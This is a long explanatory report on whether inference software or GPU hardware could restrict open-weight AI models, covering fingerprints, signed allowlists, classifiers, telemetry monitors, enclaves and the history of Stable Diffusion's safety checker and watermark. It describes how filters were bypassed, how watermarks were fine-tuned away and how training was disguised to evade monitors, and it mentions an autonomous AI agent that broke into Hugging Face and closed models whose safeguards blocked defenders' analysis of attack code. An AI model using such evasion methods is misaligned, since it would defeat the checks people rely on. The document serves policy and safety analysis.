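# Can inference software or trusted hardware restrict AI models whose weights are already public?

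## How released models are run and where a check could sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. Red Hat, the software company, traces the demand for programs that run such models at home to 2023, when Meta released Llama 2 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Google, Alibaba and OpenAI have since released open-weight models too. A company can filter requests to a model on its own servers, close users' accounts and shut the model down, but it can do none of this to downloaded copies, because they run on other people's machines.

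Control could return at two points after the weights are downloaded. One is the inference engine, the program that loads the weights and computes the model's output. The other is the accelerator, the chip that does the model's arithmetic, usually a graphics processor (GPU). How much control either could give depends on the steps between the download and the first word of output, and on who can influence each step.

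### From a file to generated text

A trained model is a long list of numbers grouped into tables called tensors. Many open models come in the safetensors format, designed by Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts a large share of them. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file begins with eight bytes that hold the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers. The format replaces pickle, an older Python method of saving data that can run arbitrary code when someone opens a file. PyTorch's *Safetensors* says a safetensors file has no executable content, so loading one cannot start a program. Hugging Face, Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI paid for an outside audit of this claim, and EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports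 that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code.

The format protects users from malicious files. It also removes a place where a developer might have put a restriction, because the file cannot contain a program that checks a licence, contacts a server or stops working on a set date. A developer could write a warning in the header, which accepts free-form notes, but anyone with the file can delete it. The weights are stored unencrypted, so the developer has no key that it could withdraw after the download.

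On personal computers the more common format is GGUF, which comes from the llama.cpp project. According to documentation published on Mintlify, a GGUF file starts with the four letters of its name and a version number, followed by the metadata, the list of tensors and the weights, so one file holds everything an engine needs to load the model. GGUF files usually hold a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits. Red Hat gives the example of Google's Gemma 4, which takes up about 60 gigabytes in its original 16-bit form and about 18 at 4 bits. The smaller copy loses some quality but fits on far cheaper hardware.

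The engine does what a user would recognise as running the model. It cuts the prompt into tokens (short pieces of words), puts them through a long series of multiplications with the weights, and gets a score for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Red Hat's account focuses on two engines. llama.cpp, a C++ program, runs on laptops and even without a GPU, and it is also the engine underneath Ollama and LM Studio, two popular desktop programs. vLLM serves many users at once from data-centre hardware. When Red Hat ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a single Nvidia H200, the two engines were about equally fast for one user, but at 64 simultaneous users vLLM produced roughly 44 times as many tokens per second. Someone running a model only for themselves therefore loses little speed by switching engines,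 while a company serving many customers may lose a lot. Both engines accept requests in the format of OpenAI's hosted service, so for an application that uses them the swap "is essentially a URL change".

The volunteers and companies that maintain these engines decide what goes into the official version, but not what runs on a given computer. Both projects publish their code under open-source licences, so anyone can make a fork, an independent copy to change and share. The llama.cpp project's page, *AI that lives on your computer*, links to instructions for building the program from source and advertises "No API keys, no telemetry, no limits".

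The engine runs on top of the driver, the chip vendor's software on the host computer. Nvidia's Linux driver has two parts. Its kernel modules run inside the operating system and manage access to the card, and its user-space libraries, including Nvidia's programming platform CUDA, turn the engine's requests into work for the GPU. With every driver release, Nvidia publishes the source code of one version of the kernel modules and explains how to build them. Its recent Blackwell chips and all later generations work only with that version. According to Nvidia's answers to developers, the move to this version did not change CUDA or the other libraries. An owner can thus rewrite the kernel part of the driver, but receives CUDA as Nvidia ships it. An engine can also run without CUDA. The llama.cpp documentation lists support for ordinary processors and for Vulkan, a programming interface that works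 with several makers' GPUs.

The owner can change the software that runs a model, but not the GPU's firmware, which is the vendor's software on the chip itself. Nvidia GPUs contain small control processors called Falcons. The Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)* describes how they start in the Ampere generation and earlier. Code in read-only memory, which nobody can alter after manufacture, checks the signature on the most privileged firmware. That firmware then checks the signatures on the less privileged firmware and loads it onto the other control processors. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, the card finishes this secure start before the computer loads the driver, so a modified driver starts too late to interfere with it.

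Nvidia moved in this direction years before anyone released a large language model. In a 2014 message, *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, Nvidia engineer Andy Ritger told the developers of Nouveau, an independent open-source driver for Nvidia cards, that some functions of the new Maxwell chips would work only with firmware that Nvidia had signed. He wrote that the list of functions was short but that he expected it to grow, and he suspected the decision would not be popular.

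These signatures cover firmware, and no step in the sequence inspects a model. The chip multiplies the weights in its memory like any other data. However, Nvidia holds a signing key for a layer that the card's owner cannot rewrite, and no model developer or engine maintainer has anything comparable.

### Attestation and secure boot

Two established techniques let somebody other than the user have a say over what a machine runs. In remote attestation a chip issues a signed report of the hardware and software in use, and a distant party acts on it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, set out the roles and the steps:

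1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into the chip, or has the chip generate one, and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then tell a genuine chip's signature from a forgery.
2. As the machine starts, each layer of software measures the next before starting it. A measurement is typically a cryptographic fingerprint, which comes out different if a single byte of the code is different. Read-only code measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the core of the operating system, and that core can measure an application.
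3. The party that wants the report sends an unpredictable number, a nonce. The chip signs the nonce together with the measurements, so that nobody can pass off last month's report as today's.
4. A verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurements with a list of known-good values.
5. A relying party receives the verifier's result and grants or withholds something: a place on the company network, a set of health records, a decryption key.

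Nvidia fills several of these roles for its own GPUs. It makes the chip, runs a verification service and keeps the known-good values, which Intel calls "golden measurements" in its description of a system that checks Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs together. A developer who worked through Nvidia's published code reported on the company's forum, in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, that the GPU's report covers the driver and the firmware image on the card. If this one user's reading is right, the report does not identify the engine or the model, so software on the host has to measure those.

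The arrangement depends on the key staying secret. Birkholz and colleagues warn that anyone who extracts it can forge reports, and that in many uses the key must be kept from the device's own owner. The protections they describe range from special hardware that resists an attacker who opens up the chip, to a sturdy case, which may be the only real barrier in a simple device such as a Bluetooth speaker.

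Attestation can restrict a user only if the relying party can withhold something the user needs. For a secret model, that can be the decryption key. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that ships an encrypted model inside its devices and releases the key only to a device that passes attestation. In data centres, NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires the operator to register the fingerprint of the complete software image, including the inference server, before the key service will release a production key. Withholding a key does not work for open weights, because the user already has the model in readable form. The relying party would have to withhold something else, such as a cloud service, a contract or the use of the chip.

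Secure boot, also called verified boot, does not depend on a remote party. The device checks a signature on each piece of code before running it and halts if the check fails. Intel's Boot Guard offers both verified boot and measured boot. Slim Bootloader's *Boot Guard*, the manual of an open-source startup program, explains that verified boot stops an unauthorised first block of code from running, whereas measured boot records what has loaded and lets the machine carry on. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives an example of each approach. An iPhone will not install an unauthorised application. Many multiplayer games use a security chip in the player's computer, the Trusted Platform Module, to prevent cheating. The penalty in that kind of arrangement is exclusion from the match, but the computer still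 runs whatever its owner likes.

CNAS proposes adding a security module to data-centre AI chips that would stop a chip from operating without valid, up-to-date firmware. Where a regulator wants it, the chip would also need a current operating licence, a signed permission that expires unless the manufacturer or the regulator renews it. The module would therefore control the chip's ability to compute, which someone who has open weights still needs. The proposal is mainly about enforcing export controls, and it concerns who may use a chip rather than which model the chip runs.

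With an expiring permission, the verifier may also be unreachable, a problem Birkholz and colleagues note for attestation in general. One of the main attractions of llama.cpp is that it runs models without a network connection. A check that needs an outside answer must either block offline machines or let them through, and if it lets them through, anyone can avoid it by disconnecting.

### Three questions and three kinds of user

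Any control on this path can be judged by what it can recognise, who can remove it and which machines it reaches.

Secure boot is good at recognising code that carries the vendor's signature, but a downloaded model has no such signature. A quantised copy also has different bytes from the file the developer released. A control meant for models therefore has to identify them by some other property, or identify the user or the chip instead.

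A check is harder to remove the lower it sits in the system. A computer's owner can replace the inference engine with one command and rebuild the kernel part of the driver with some effort, but cannot sign firmware without Nvidia's key. Lower checks also tend to cover fewer machines. A check inside llama.cpp would arrive on every kind of machine the software supports, and the project's list includes Apple laptops, gaming cards, Intel and AMD graphics chips and Nvidia's data-centre GPUs. A check inside an accelerator exists only in chips that a manufacturer builds or updates to contain it, and it has no effect on a computer that runs the model on its ordinary processor. According to *Inference engines*, the software company Docker's guide to its tool for running models locally, llama.cpp can run models this way on any Linux machine with a common 64-bit chip.

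The answers also depend on who runs the model. A compliant company runs models for customers or staff, signs contracts and expects audits. It will leave a control on because a law or a client requires it, and may even want attestation as proof of good conduct. A control can therefore work for such a company even if it is quite easy to remove.

Casual users keep the defaults. Docker's tool, for example, runs llama.cpp by default and needs no configuration, so a person can get answers from a model after a single command and never learn which engine produced them. Anything the maintainers put into the standard version would apply to these users until an equally convenient version without it became available.

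A determined weight holder will spend money, time and skill to run the model without restriction. This person reads source code, changes engines, buys older hardware and may open the case. CNAS similarly grades the settings for its own mechanisms as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial, and cautions that commercial versions of the technology are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. Tamper-evident chips, which show marks after interference, could be enough where inspectors visit occasionally, but they do little against someone nobody inspects. The determined weight holder also needs only one way to run the model without restriction, and if that is a modified engine, publishing it lets casual users run it too.

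## What an inference engine or a chip could recognise

*What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, a forum post from August 2026, proposes that a GPU should refuse to load a model unless the model comes with proof that it met a safety standard. The post argues that open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones but lack the filters and monitoring that companies run on their own servers. It proposes GPUs as the place for the check because powerful models need them and they are scarce.

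The proposal is based on website certificates. Organisations known as certificate authorities issue these, and a browser warns the visitor when a site has no certificate from an authority it trusts. Under the proposal, a safety authority would issue certificates to models, and the GPU would check for them.

A web authority has an easier job, because a program can test in seconds whether an applicant controls a web address and holds a particular encryption key. The post concedes that nobody has a comparable test for whether a model is safe. Users also have little reason to switch off a browser's warning, because it protects them, whereas a GPU that refuses a model acts against its owner's wishes.

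The author does not know who the safety authority would be, or how it would judge a model. Instead of judging safety, the author suggests checking whether a model has been altered. If AI companies generally release models with decent safeguards, the GPU could run only the original published versions. That would also stop researchers and hobbyists from running harmless models they had fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples). As a concession, the author suggests applying the rule only to models at or above ASL-3, a tier for systems with markedly more dangerous capabilities in the safety scale of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

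The author also asks why Nvidia would agree to limit what its chips can run, when demand for those chips is the source of its growth. Nvidia's recent conduct gives little reason to expect that it would. According to Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*, Nvidia signed an open letter in July 2026 that opposed broad restrictions on open-weight models but accepted targeted safeguards. In September its chief executive announced a deal to buy Hugging Face and promised, in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), that Hugging Face would keep supporting open-weight models "from every model builder".

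The author built a proof of concept on the trusted execution environment in AMD's server processors, a protected area meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's operator, and came to think that incentives and industry agreement were bigger obstacles than technology. But a protected area only guarantees that a check runs as written. Someone still has to decide which property of a model the check should test. The candidates are the exact file, a signature, the text going in and out, and the pattern of computation.

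### Blocklists of file fingerprints

The simplest check compares a file with a list of forbidden ones. The engine or vendor software would compute the file's fingerprint with a function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and refuse to load the file if its fingerprint is on the list. Two different files practically never share a fingerprint, so the check would almost never block the wrong model.

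A check against a list of SHA-256 values would miss any file that differs at all from the listed one. For example, a file containing only the character 0 is stored as the bits 00110000, and its SHA-256 value begins 5feceb66 in hexadecimal. Changing the last bit turns the character into a 1, and the value then begins 6b86b273. SHA-256 is designed so that changing any one bit of a file alters about half the bits of the result, and nobody can tell from the two values that the files were nearly the same.

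Ordinary use of a model changes far more than one bit. A simple form of 4-bit quantisation divides each group of weights by a common scale and rounds the results to whole numbers from −8 to 7. With a scale of 0.05, a weight of 0.2371 becomes 5, which the engine converts back to 0.25. Rounding billions of weights this way produces a file that shares almost no bytes with the original. Full fine-tuning keeps the format but slightly changes nearly every weight. Most people who do this are trying to fit a model onto a laptop or teach it a specialised task, and they defeat the fingerprint without meaning to.

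People also publish quantised copies constantly. Hugging Face's chief executive, Delangue (2026), counted 176,000 public models in GGUF, the usual format for quantised copies. About 9,700 of them were new in April, up from an average of about 5,100 a month from October to February. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models on Hugging Face, found no single label that marks a model as quantised, so it had to guess by searching names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit".

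A more tolerant test would look for similarities that suggest one model descends from another. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes evaluating such tests by giving the method a fine-tuned model and a pool of, say, ten candidates, including its real parent and grandparent, and checking whether it picks out those two. *Witness Overlap* (2026) studied descent within 16 model families, covering 160 descendants. The largest models in that set had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models at issue in the GPU proposal. Developers can also hide a mark in the weights before release. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, judge that such marks survive ordinary fine-tuning but carry no strong guarantee against an attacker who adapts to them.

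Even a perfect ancestry test would leave the harder problem of identifying a model's purpose, which its parent does not determine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Such a model has the same parent as a tutor or translation tool fine-tuned from the same release, so a blocklist based on family would have to ban both or neither.

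Fingerprints suit a company that wants to confirm it is running exactly the version it approved, because changing even one bit causes a mismatch. Nvidia's data-centre configuration uses them for this reason.

### Allowlists of signed models

An allowlist lets a model run only if somebody has approved it. The natural tool is a digital signature, like those that already protect GPU firmware. An authority signs the model's fingerprint, and the engine or chip checks the signature before loading the file. Altering the model invalidates the signature, so an altered copy won't load. The post's "only original models" rule is an allowlist of this kind.

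Every useful change to a model also invalidates its signature, so someone has to decide whether to sign the modified version. Huang says Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the site's mid-year report, gives 2.96 million public model repositories, up from 2.43 million. If the earlier figure dates from January, the site gained more than 2,000 repositories a day.

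Models derived from public ones would need signatures too, and the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba have many derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in a report quoted by the analyst firm Constellation Research, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing every day in the first seven months of 2026. Alibaba's own count, according to Fortune (2026), is over 300,000, perhaps because it covers more than one site. If a reviewer could clear a derivative in one hour, which is very little time for judging what a model might do, keeping up with the new ones would take about 25 reviewers working every day of the week. Clearing the 151,448 that Hugging Face counted would take one person roughly 75 years of full-time work.

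Some of this load is easy to remove, because many derivatives are plain conversions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models, gives the example of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had eighteen direct descendants. Five were fine-tunes and the other thirteen were quantised copies. A developer could produce the common quantised sizes itself and sign them at release. Developers do not generally do this now. According to The AI Wire's summary, Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models. The community made the rest, and an allowlist would block those copies until somebody signed them or published signed equivalents.

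Fine-tunes have no such shortcut, because each one is a new model whose behaviour depends on what its maker trained it on. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7 per cent of downloads went to models at least two rounds of derivation from the original. Its researchers hired four people to look up basic facts about popular models by hand, such as whether a model derived from another and whether its maker had documented the training data. Neither the site's data nor the models' own descriptions reliably supplied these facts. An authority would start from the same patchy records and would also have to judge whether each model was safe.

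The best argument for an allowlist is that downloads are extremely concentrated. According to The AI Wire, 1.5 per cent of repositories account for 99.2 per cent of downloads, so a list of about 44,000 entries would cover nearly everything people download. That is long but manageable for an organisation. But the popular files are mostly old and small. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1 per cent. One small model, used to compare the meaning of texts, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. A list that covered 99 per cent of downloads could therefore omit many of the powerful models, and their variants, that someone would want to restrict.

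The ASL-3 concession would instead exempt ordinary models and require signatures only for dangerous ones, which would greatly shorten the list. But the engine would again have to recognise dangerous models, because an unsigned file could be either a harmless small model or an altered copy of a dangerous one. It cannot measure how dangerous a model is while loading it, but it can count the parameters from the file's list of tensors. A size threshold is therefore probably the most workable version of the proposal. Most users would be unaffected, but regulators would have to lower the threshold whenever smaller models became capable enough to cause concern, and each reduction would bring more hobbyists under the rule.

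### A classifier inside the engine

A safety classifier is a second, usually smaller model that checks a request before the main model answers it, checks the answer as the main model produces it, and stops the exchange if either looks harmful. For open-weight models, the engine is the obvious place to put one because it has the prompt as readable text before splitting it into tokens, and the answer as readable text after converting the output back into words.

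Among the designs here, only a classifier examines what the model is being used for. It works the same way whether the weights are original, quantised or fine-tuned, so the number of derivatives, which is a problem for an allowlist, does not matter. However, it requires extra computation on a machine that may already have barely enough capacity to run the main model.

Harmful text can have a legitimate purpose, however. In the summer of 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The AI Wire reports that when the company's staff tried to analyse the attack code with leading closed models, the models' safeguards blocked the work. The staff finished the analysis with a quantised copy of an open model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines. Attackers and defenders can type nearly the same request about the same code, so a filter that checks only the text will either block both or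 allow both.

Companies partly make up for this with information that a local program lacks, since a provider can link many conversations to one account and check who the customer is. According to the GPU proposal, Anthropic used this sort of monitoring, across many turns of a conversation, to detect what the proposal calls the first reported espionage campaign run by AI. The proposal adds that such monitoring depends on control of the server or of the software in which the model works. A classifier in a copy of llama.cpp on a private laptop has only one user's text, and nobody receives its alerts. Sending reports would remove the privacy that leads many people to run models locally.

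A filter is also easy to remove, because it is a separate classifier and the main model computes the same answer without it. Casper and colleagues think filters are valuable to release alongside open weights but call them "trivial" for anyone with the model to disable. A compliant company may leave a filter on, and casual users may never notice it, but it won't stop someone who has the weights and is determined to remove it.

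### What a chip can tell from the arithmetic

Moving the check into the accelerator would make it harder to remove, but the chip has far less to go on than the engine. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying a table of weights, W, by a list of numbers, x, that represents the text so far. Each number in the result is a sum of products:

yᵢ = Wᵢ₁x₁ + Wᵢ₂x₂ + … + Wᵢₙxₙ

Multiplying a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns by a list of 4,096 numbers takes about 16.8 million multiplications, each followed by an addition. The chip does the same operations for a chemistry lesson and for instructions on making a poison. It receives numbers instead of words, because the engine has already converted the text and keeps the vocabulary needed to convert it back. Weather simulations and computer graphics also use matrix multiplication, so the operation does not prove that an AI model is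 running.

A chip seldom receives a model's weights as a file. The engine copies blocks of numbers into the GPU's memory, often after converting them to another number type, and may split a large model across several cards. Nothing marks a block as part of a particular model. To check a signature, the chip would need the engine or driver to present the model in an agreed form, and it would have to refuse to do arithmetic on any data that had not gone through that procedure, including data for a weather simulation.

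Changing a model's behaviour need not change the chip's work either. A fine-tuned copy normally has tables of weights of the same sizes as its parent's, so it needs the same number of multiplications in the same order. For each word, the chip does nearly the same work for a model that refuses dangerous requests as for a copy whose safeguards somebody has removed.

Training and inference load a chip differently, and researchers have used this to classify workloads from outside, mainly so that governments could check agreements about training large models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, using power consumption, network traffic, and how busy the processors and memory were. That figure comes from cooperative cloud computing, where nobody was trying to hide anything.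 Ansari considers accuracy undemonstrated when people deliberately disguise their workloads.

Two studies published since then have tested disguised workloads. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory in use, once a second. Across 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to data-centre chips, their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the classifier had not been trained on that disguise. The false-positive rate on ordinary work was about 3 per cent, so the classifier would flag around 300 GPUs in a fleet of 10,000 doing no training. An inspector could follow those up, but chips that shut down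 automatically would cut off legitimate users.

The readings come through software that the machine's operator controls, so an operator could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models absent from its training data. Training was recognisable mostly by the optimiser update, the moment in each training step when the chip writes the adjusted weights back to memory, which has no counterpart in inference. They then disguised training as inference in four ways and tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three.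 It detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of the disguises and between 48 and 88 per cent under the fourth. Adding a rule aimed at the optimiser update raised that last figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. These results come from a single GPU, and the method needs a probe on the cable and probably continuous monitoring on site, which is conceivable in a data centre under treaty inspection but not in private homes.

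These results are impressive for detecting training, but restricting open-weight models is a different problem. People who download a model mostly do inference, which the treaty proposals behind this research generally permit. The 95 per cent figure and the later ones concern only whether a chip is training, not which model is running or what the operator wants from it. A detector might pick up the fine-tuning of a downloaded model, but the traces would not show whether the aim was to remove its safeguards or to teach it medical vocabulary.

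Some work gets closer to identifying models. Rahman and Tajdari describe WAVE, a system that used detailed performance counters to tell families of inference workloads apart with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but added 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which magnetic signals from a GPU's power cable revealed the structure of a neural network. With enough refinement, a chip or a probe might identify a model's architecture with little overhead. Since a safe and an unsafe variant usually share an architecture, this would be about as useful to a regulator as the ancestry tests.

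### Encrypting weights before release

Recognition is unnecessary if the model can run only on approved hardware. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes how this protects models that a company has not released. The company stores the weights encrypted, and a processor decrypts them only inside a hardware enclave, a trusted execution environment with its own keys built into the chip. The processor encrypts whatever leaves the enclave. The company can withhold the decryption key until the enclave passes attestation. A thief who copied the disk or broke into the server's operating system would get only encrypted data.

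Several recent designs extend the idea to models that run on the customer's own machine. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes licensing weights to one device's trusted hardware so that the customer cannot move them to another, and presents this as a new use of the technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reviews two related systems. DistilLock (2025) keeps a company's model in an enclave on the user's device. The user can use it to train a smaller model but cannot read its weights. TBNet (2024) splits a model into a part inside the enclave and a part outside, and lets data pass only from the outer part to the inner one. The review concludes that current hardware can protect weights without special governance chips, but that most such systems still run on ordinary processors rather than GPUs, which limits their use for large models.

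Other schemes rely on mathematics alone. The developer transforms the weights W into a published version W′ that gives the same answers but is meant to conceal the originals. Yang and colleagues supplied the precise definitions that such schemes had lacked. In their basic test, an attacker receives W′ and returns a guess, W\*, at the original weights, and wins if the guess is close enough to W. A scheme passes if every efficient attacker's chance of winning is negligible:

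Pr[W\* is close to W] ≤ ε, for some negligible ε

A stricter test covers schemes that deliberately make W′ slow so that the developer can reserve the fast version for authorised users. The attacker wins by getting the right answers with less computation than W′ needs. Any scheme that passes this test also passes the basic one, provided that recovering W would take little computation compared with the slowdown, because someone who had recovered W could run it at full speed. A scheme can pass the basic test and still fail this one, because an attacker may find a shortcut without learning W. Yang and colleagues applied the definitions to TaylorMLP, a prominent scheme that makes its published weights up to eight times slower to run. They recovered the original weights, so TaylorMLP failed even the basic test.

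Better schemes may follow, and enclaves may move onto faster chips, but a developer has to choose this protection before publishing. Sealing the weights also removes much of what people want from open weights, so a sealed model that runs on a customer's device is closer to a hosted service than to an open release. The volunteers who made nearly all the GGUF conversions of Qwen could not have made them from sealed files, and a researcher could not examine the weights for hidden faults.

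None of this can restrict a model that is already public. When evaluators found in 2025 that an update to GPT-4o encouraged self-harm, OpenAI was able to withdraw it because the model ran on its own servers. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote about it, and they know of no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies. Even if OpenAI published an encrypted edition, the unencrypted copies would still load.

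## What happened to safeguards in open-source model software

Developers have released models with filters and watermarks in the accompanying open-source code. The best-documented case is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI made public on 22 August 2022. A week later, in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL·E was that Stability AI had "released the whole thing". Anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run it at home.

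### The Stable Diffusion safety checker

Stable Diffusion was released with two safeguards. According to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the example image-generation program included a "Safety Checker Module" to reduce explicit images and an invisible watermark to help viewers recognise images as machine-made. Both safeguards were in the program, and the weights could generate images without them. Stability AI described the checker as "included by default" in its announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, and told users that they could readily adjust its settings. The model's licence made whoever ran it responsible for using it ethically and legally.

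The developers did not document how the checker worked, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked it out from the code. After the model had made a picture, the program passed it to CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts images and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. CLIP gives a picture and a good caption for it similar embeddings. The checker held 17 stored embeddings, each representing an unwanted concept, and measured how closely the picture's embedding u pointed in the same direction as each stored embedding c:

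cos(u, c) = (u · c) / (|u| |c|)

Each of the 17 concepts had its own threshold, and if the picture scored above any threshold, the program showed the user a black image instead. If the picture was close to one of three further "special care" embeddings, the program made the check stricter by lowering the 17 thresholds.

The code contained the embeddings but not the words behind them. The developers had hidden the concepts on purpose, according to an edit to the model's Hugging Face page titled *Add safety module functionality to readme*. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit material. Rando and colleagues then computed embeddings for a long list of sexual words and compared each with the stored ones. They recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two.

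All 17 forbidden concepts concerned sex or nudity. The checker therefore let through violence and gore, including violent pictures of children, even though the three special-care concepts all referred to children. It was also unreliable at blocking sexual images. Asking for many unrelated details in a scene moved the picture's embedding away from the forbidden concepts, and one such prompt got explicit images past the checker about half the time.

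The checker also blocked harmless images. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". They did not try to measure an overall error rate. In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, a study of inappropriate images from image generators, Schramowski (2023) did not use the built-in checker for measurement because it flagged too many harmless pictures. Schramowski still thought it suitable for warning users.

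Copies without the checker were probably circulating before the official version had one. Stability AI announced the model's release to researchers on 10 August and released it to the public on 22 August. According to Rando and colleagues, the developers added the checker only three days before the public release, or about 19 August. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August, after somebody had reportedly leaked the model on the message board 4chan. If both dates are right, the leaked copy had no checker. Stability AI's chief executive, Emad Mostaque, called the leak "unfortunate" in a TechCrunch article of 24 August that Mind Matters (2022) quoted, adding that users could disable the checker anyway.

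Removing the safety checker soon became even easier when version 0.5.1 of Hugging Face's diffusers library, a widely used toolkit for running image models, added an option to load Stable Diffusion without it. The maintainers kept the checker on by default. A post in *Lesson 9 official topic*, a discussion thread for an online machine-learning course, recommended the option for experiments and research but warned against using it in anything the public could reach, because that might breach the model's licence.

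Rando and colleagues thought that developers should remove sexual material from the training data rather than filter the output. According to the model description for the later Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stability AI used an automatic detector to filter explicit images out of the training set, and called the result a partial mitigation. A user cannot switch off this kind of safeguard by editing the program, because the model has seen fewer examples of the unwanted material. However, anyone with the weights can train the model further on their own images.

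People often train public image models further. For *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched model descriptions on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, for variants made to depict identifiable people. They found nearly 35,000, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times since November 2022. The download count doesn't measure how many pictures people made or how many of those were abusive. But a large public supply of modified models had developed within three years of Stable Diffusion's release.

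### Moving the watermark into the weights

Stable Diffusion's watermark was as vulnerable as its safety checker. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues noted in *The Stable Signature* (2023) that a user could remove the watermark by disabling a single line of the source code. Their method, developed largely at Meta, trains the model itself to produce watermarked images, so the watermark doesn't depend on the surrounding code.

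Stable Diffusion and similar models first produce a compressed version of a picture, which a part of the model called the decoder expands into the full image. Fernandez and colleagues trained two small networks together, one to hide a string of bits in a picture and one to read the string back after edits such as cropping and compression. They kept only the second network. They then chose a fixed 48-bit signature and trained the decoder a little further so that the second network could recover the signature from its pictures, while penalising visible changes. This took 100 training steps on fewer than 500 images, or about one minute on one GPU.

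To test a suspicious picture, the model's owner extracts 48 bits and counts how many match the signature. An unmarked picture should match each bit with probability one half, like a coin toss, so the chance that it matches at least τ of them by luck is:

P(M ≥ τ) = Σ C(48, k) / 2⁴⁸, summed over k from τ to 48

Here M is the number of matching bits, and C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose which k bits match. With τ = 41, the chance of wrongly flagging a picture is about 3 in 10 million. At a stricter setting that would wrongly flag one picture in a billion, the test detected 99 per cent of the model's unedited pictures. It detected 84 per cent after nine-tenths of the picture was cropped away, and 65 per cent after cropping, brightening and compression combined.

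The method could also trace individual users if each received a copy with a different signature. Fernandez and colleagues estimated that, among 100,000 users, they could identify the right one 98 per cent of the time from an unedited picture and 40 per cent of the time after the combined edits. This suits a company that licenses copies individually, but it does not work for a public download, where everyone gets the same file and nobody records who passes it on.

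These tests mostly concerned people who edit the picture, but someone with the weights can also edit the model. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Signature is Unstable*, fine-tuned the marked decoder until its pictures no longer carried the signature, and found that the pictures still looked as good. This is unsurprising, since inserting the mark also takes little training. Moving the safeguard into the weights did make it harder to remove, because removal now takes a short training job instead of deleting a line of code, but one person can do this and publish the cleaned decoder for everyone else. Even an intact watermark only helps others recognise a picture afterwards and does not prevent anyone from making it.

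### Face-swapping tools after their authors stop

Somdev Sangwan built a check against misuse into his free program Roop, and also stopped work on it because he was unhappy with how people used it. Roop replaces the face in a video with another, using one photograph and no training. Sangwan told users to get consent from the person shown and to label the result as a deepfake. The instructions for a companion tool, which added Roop to a popular interface for Stable Diffusion, warned that he might shut the project down or add watermarks if the law required it.

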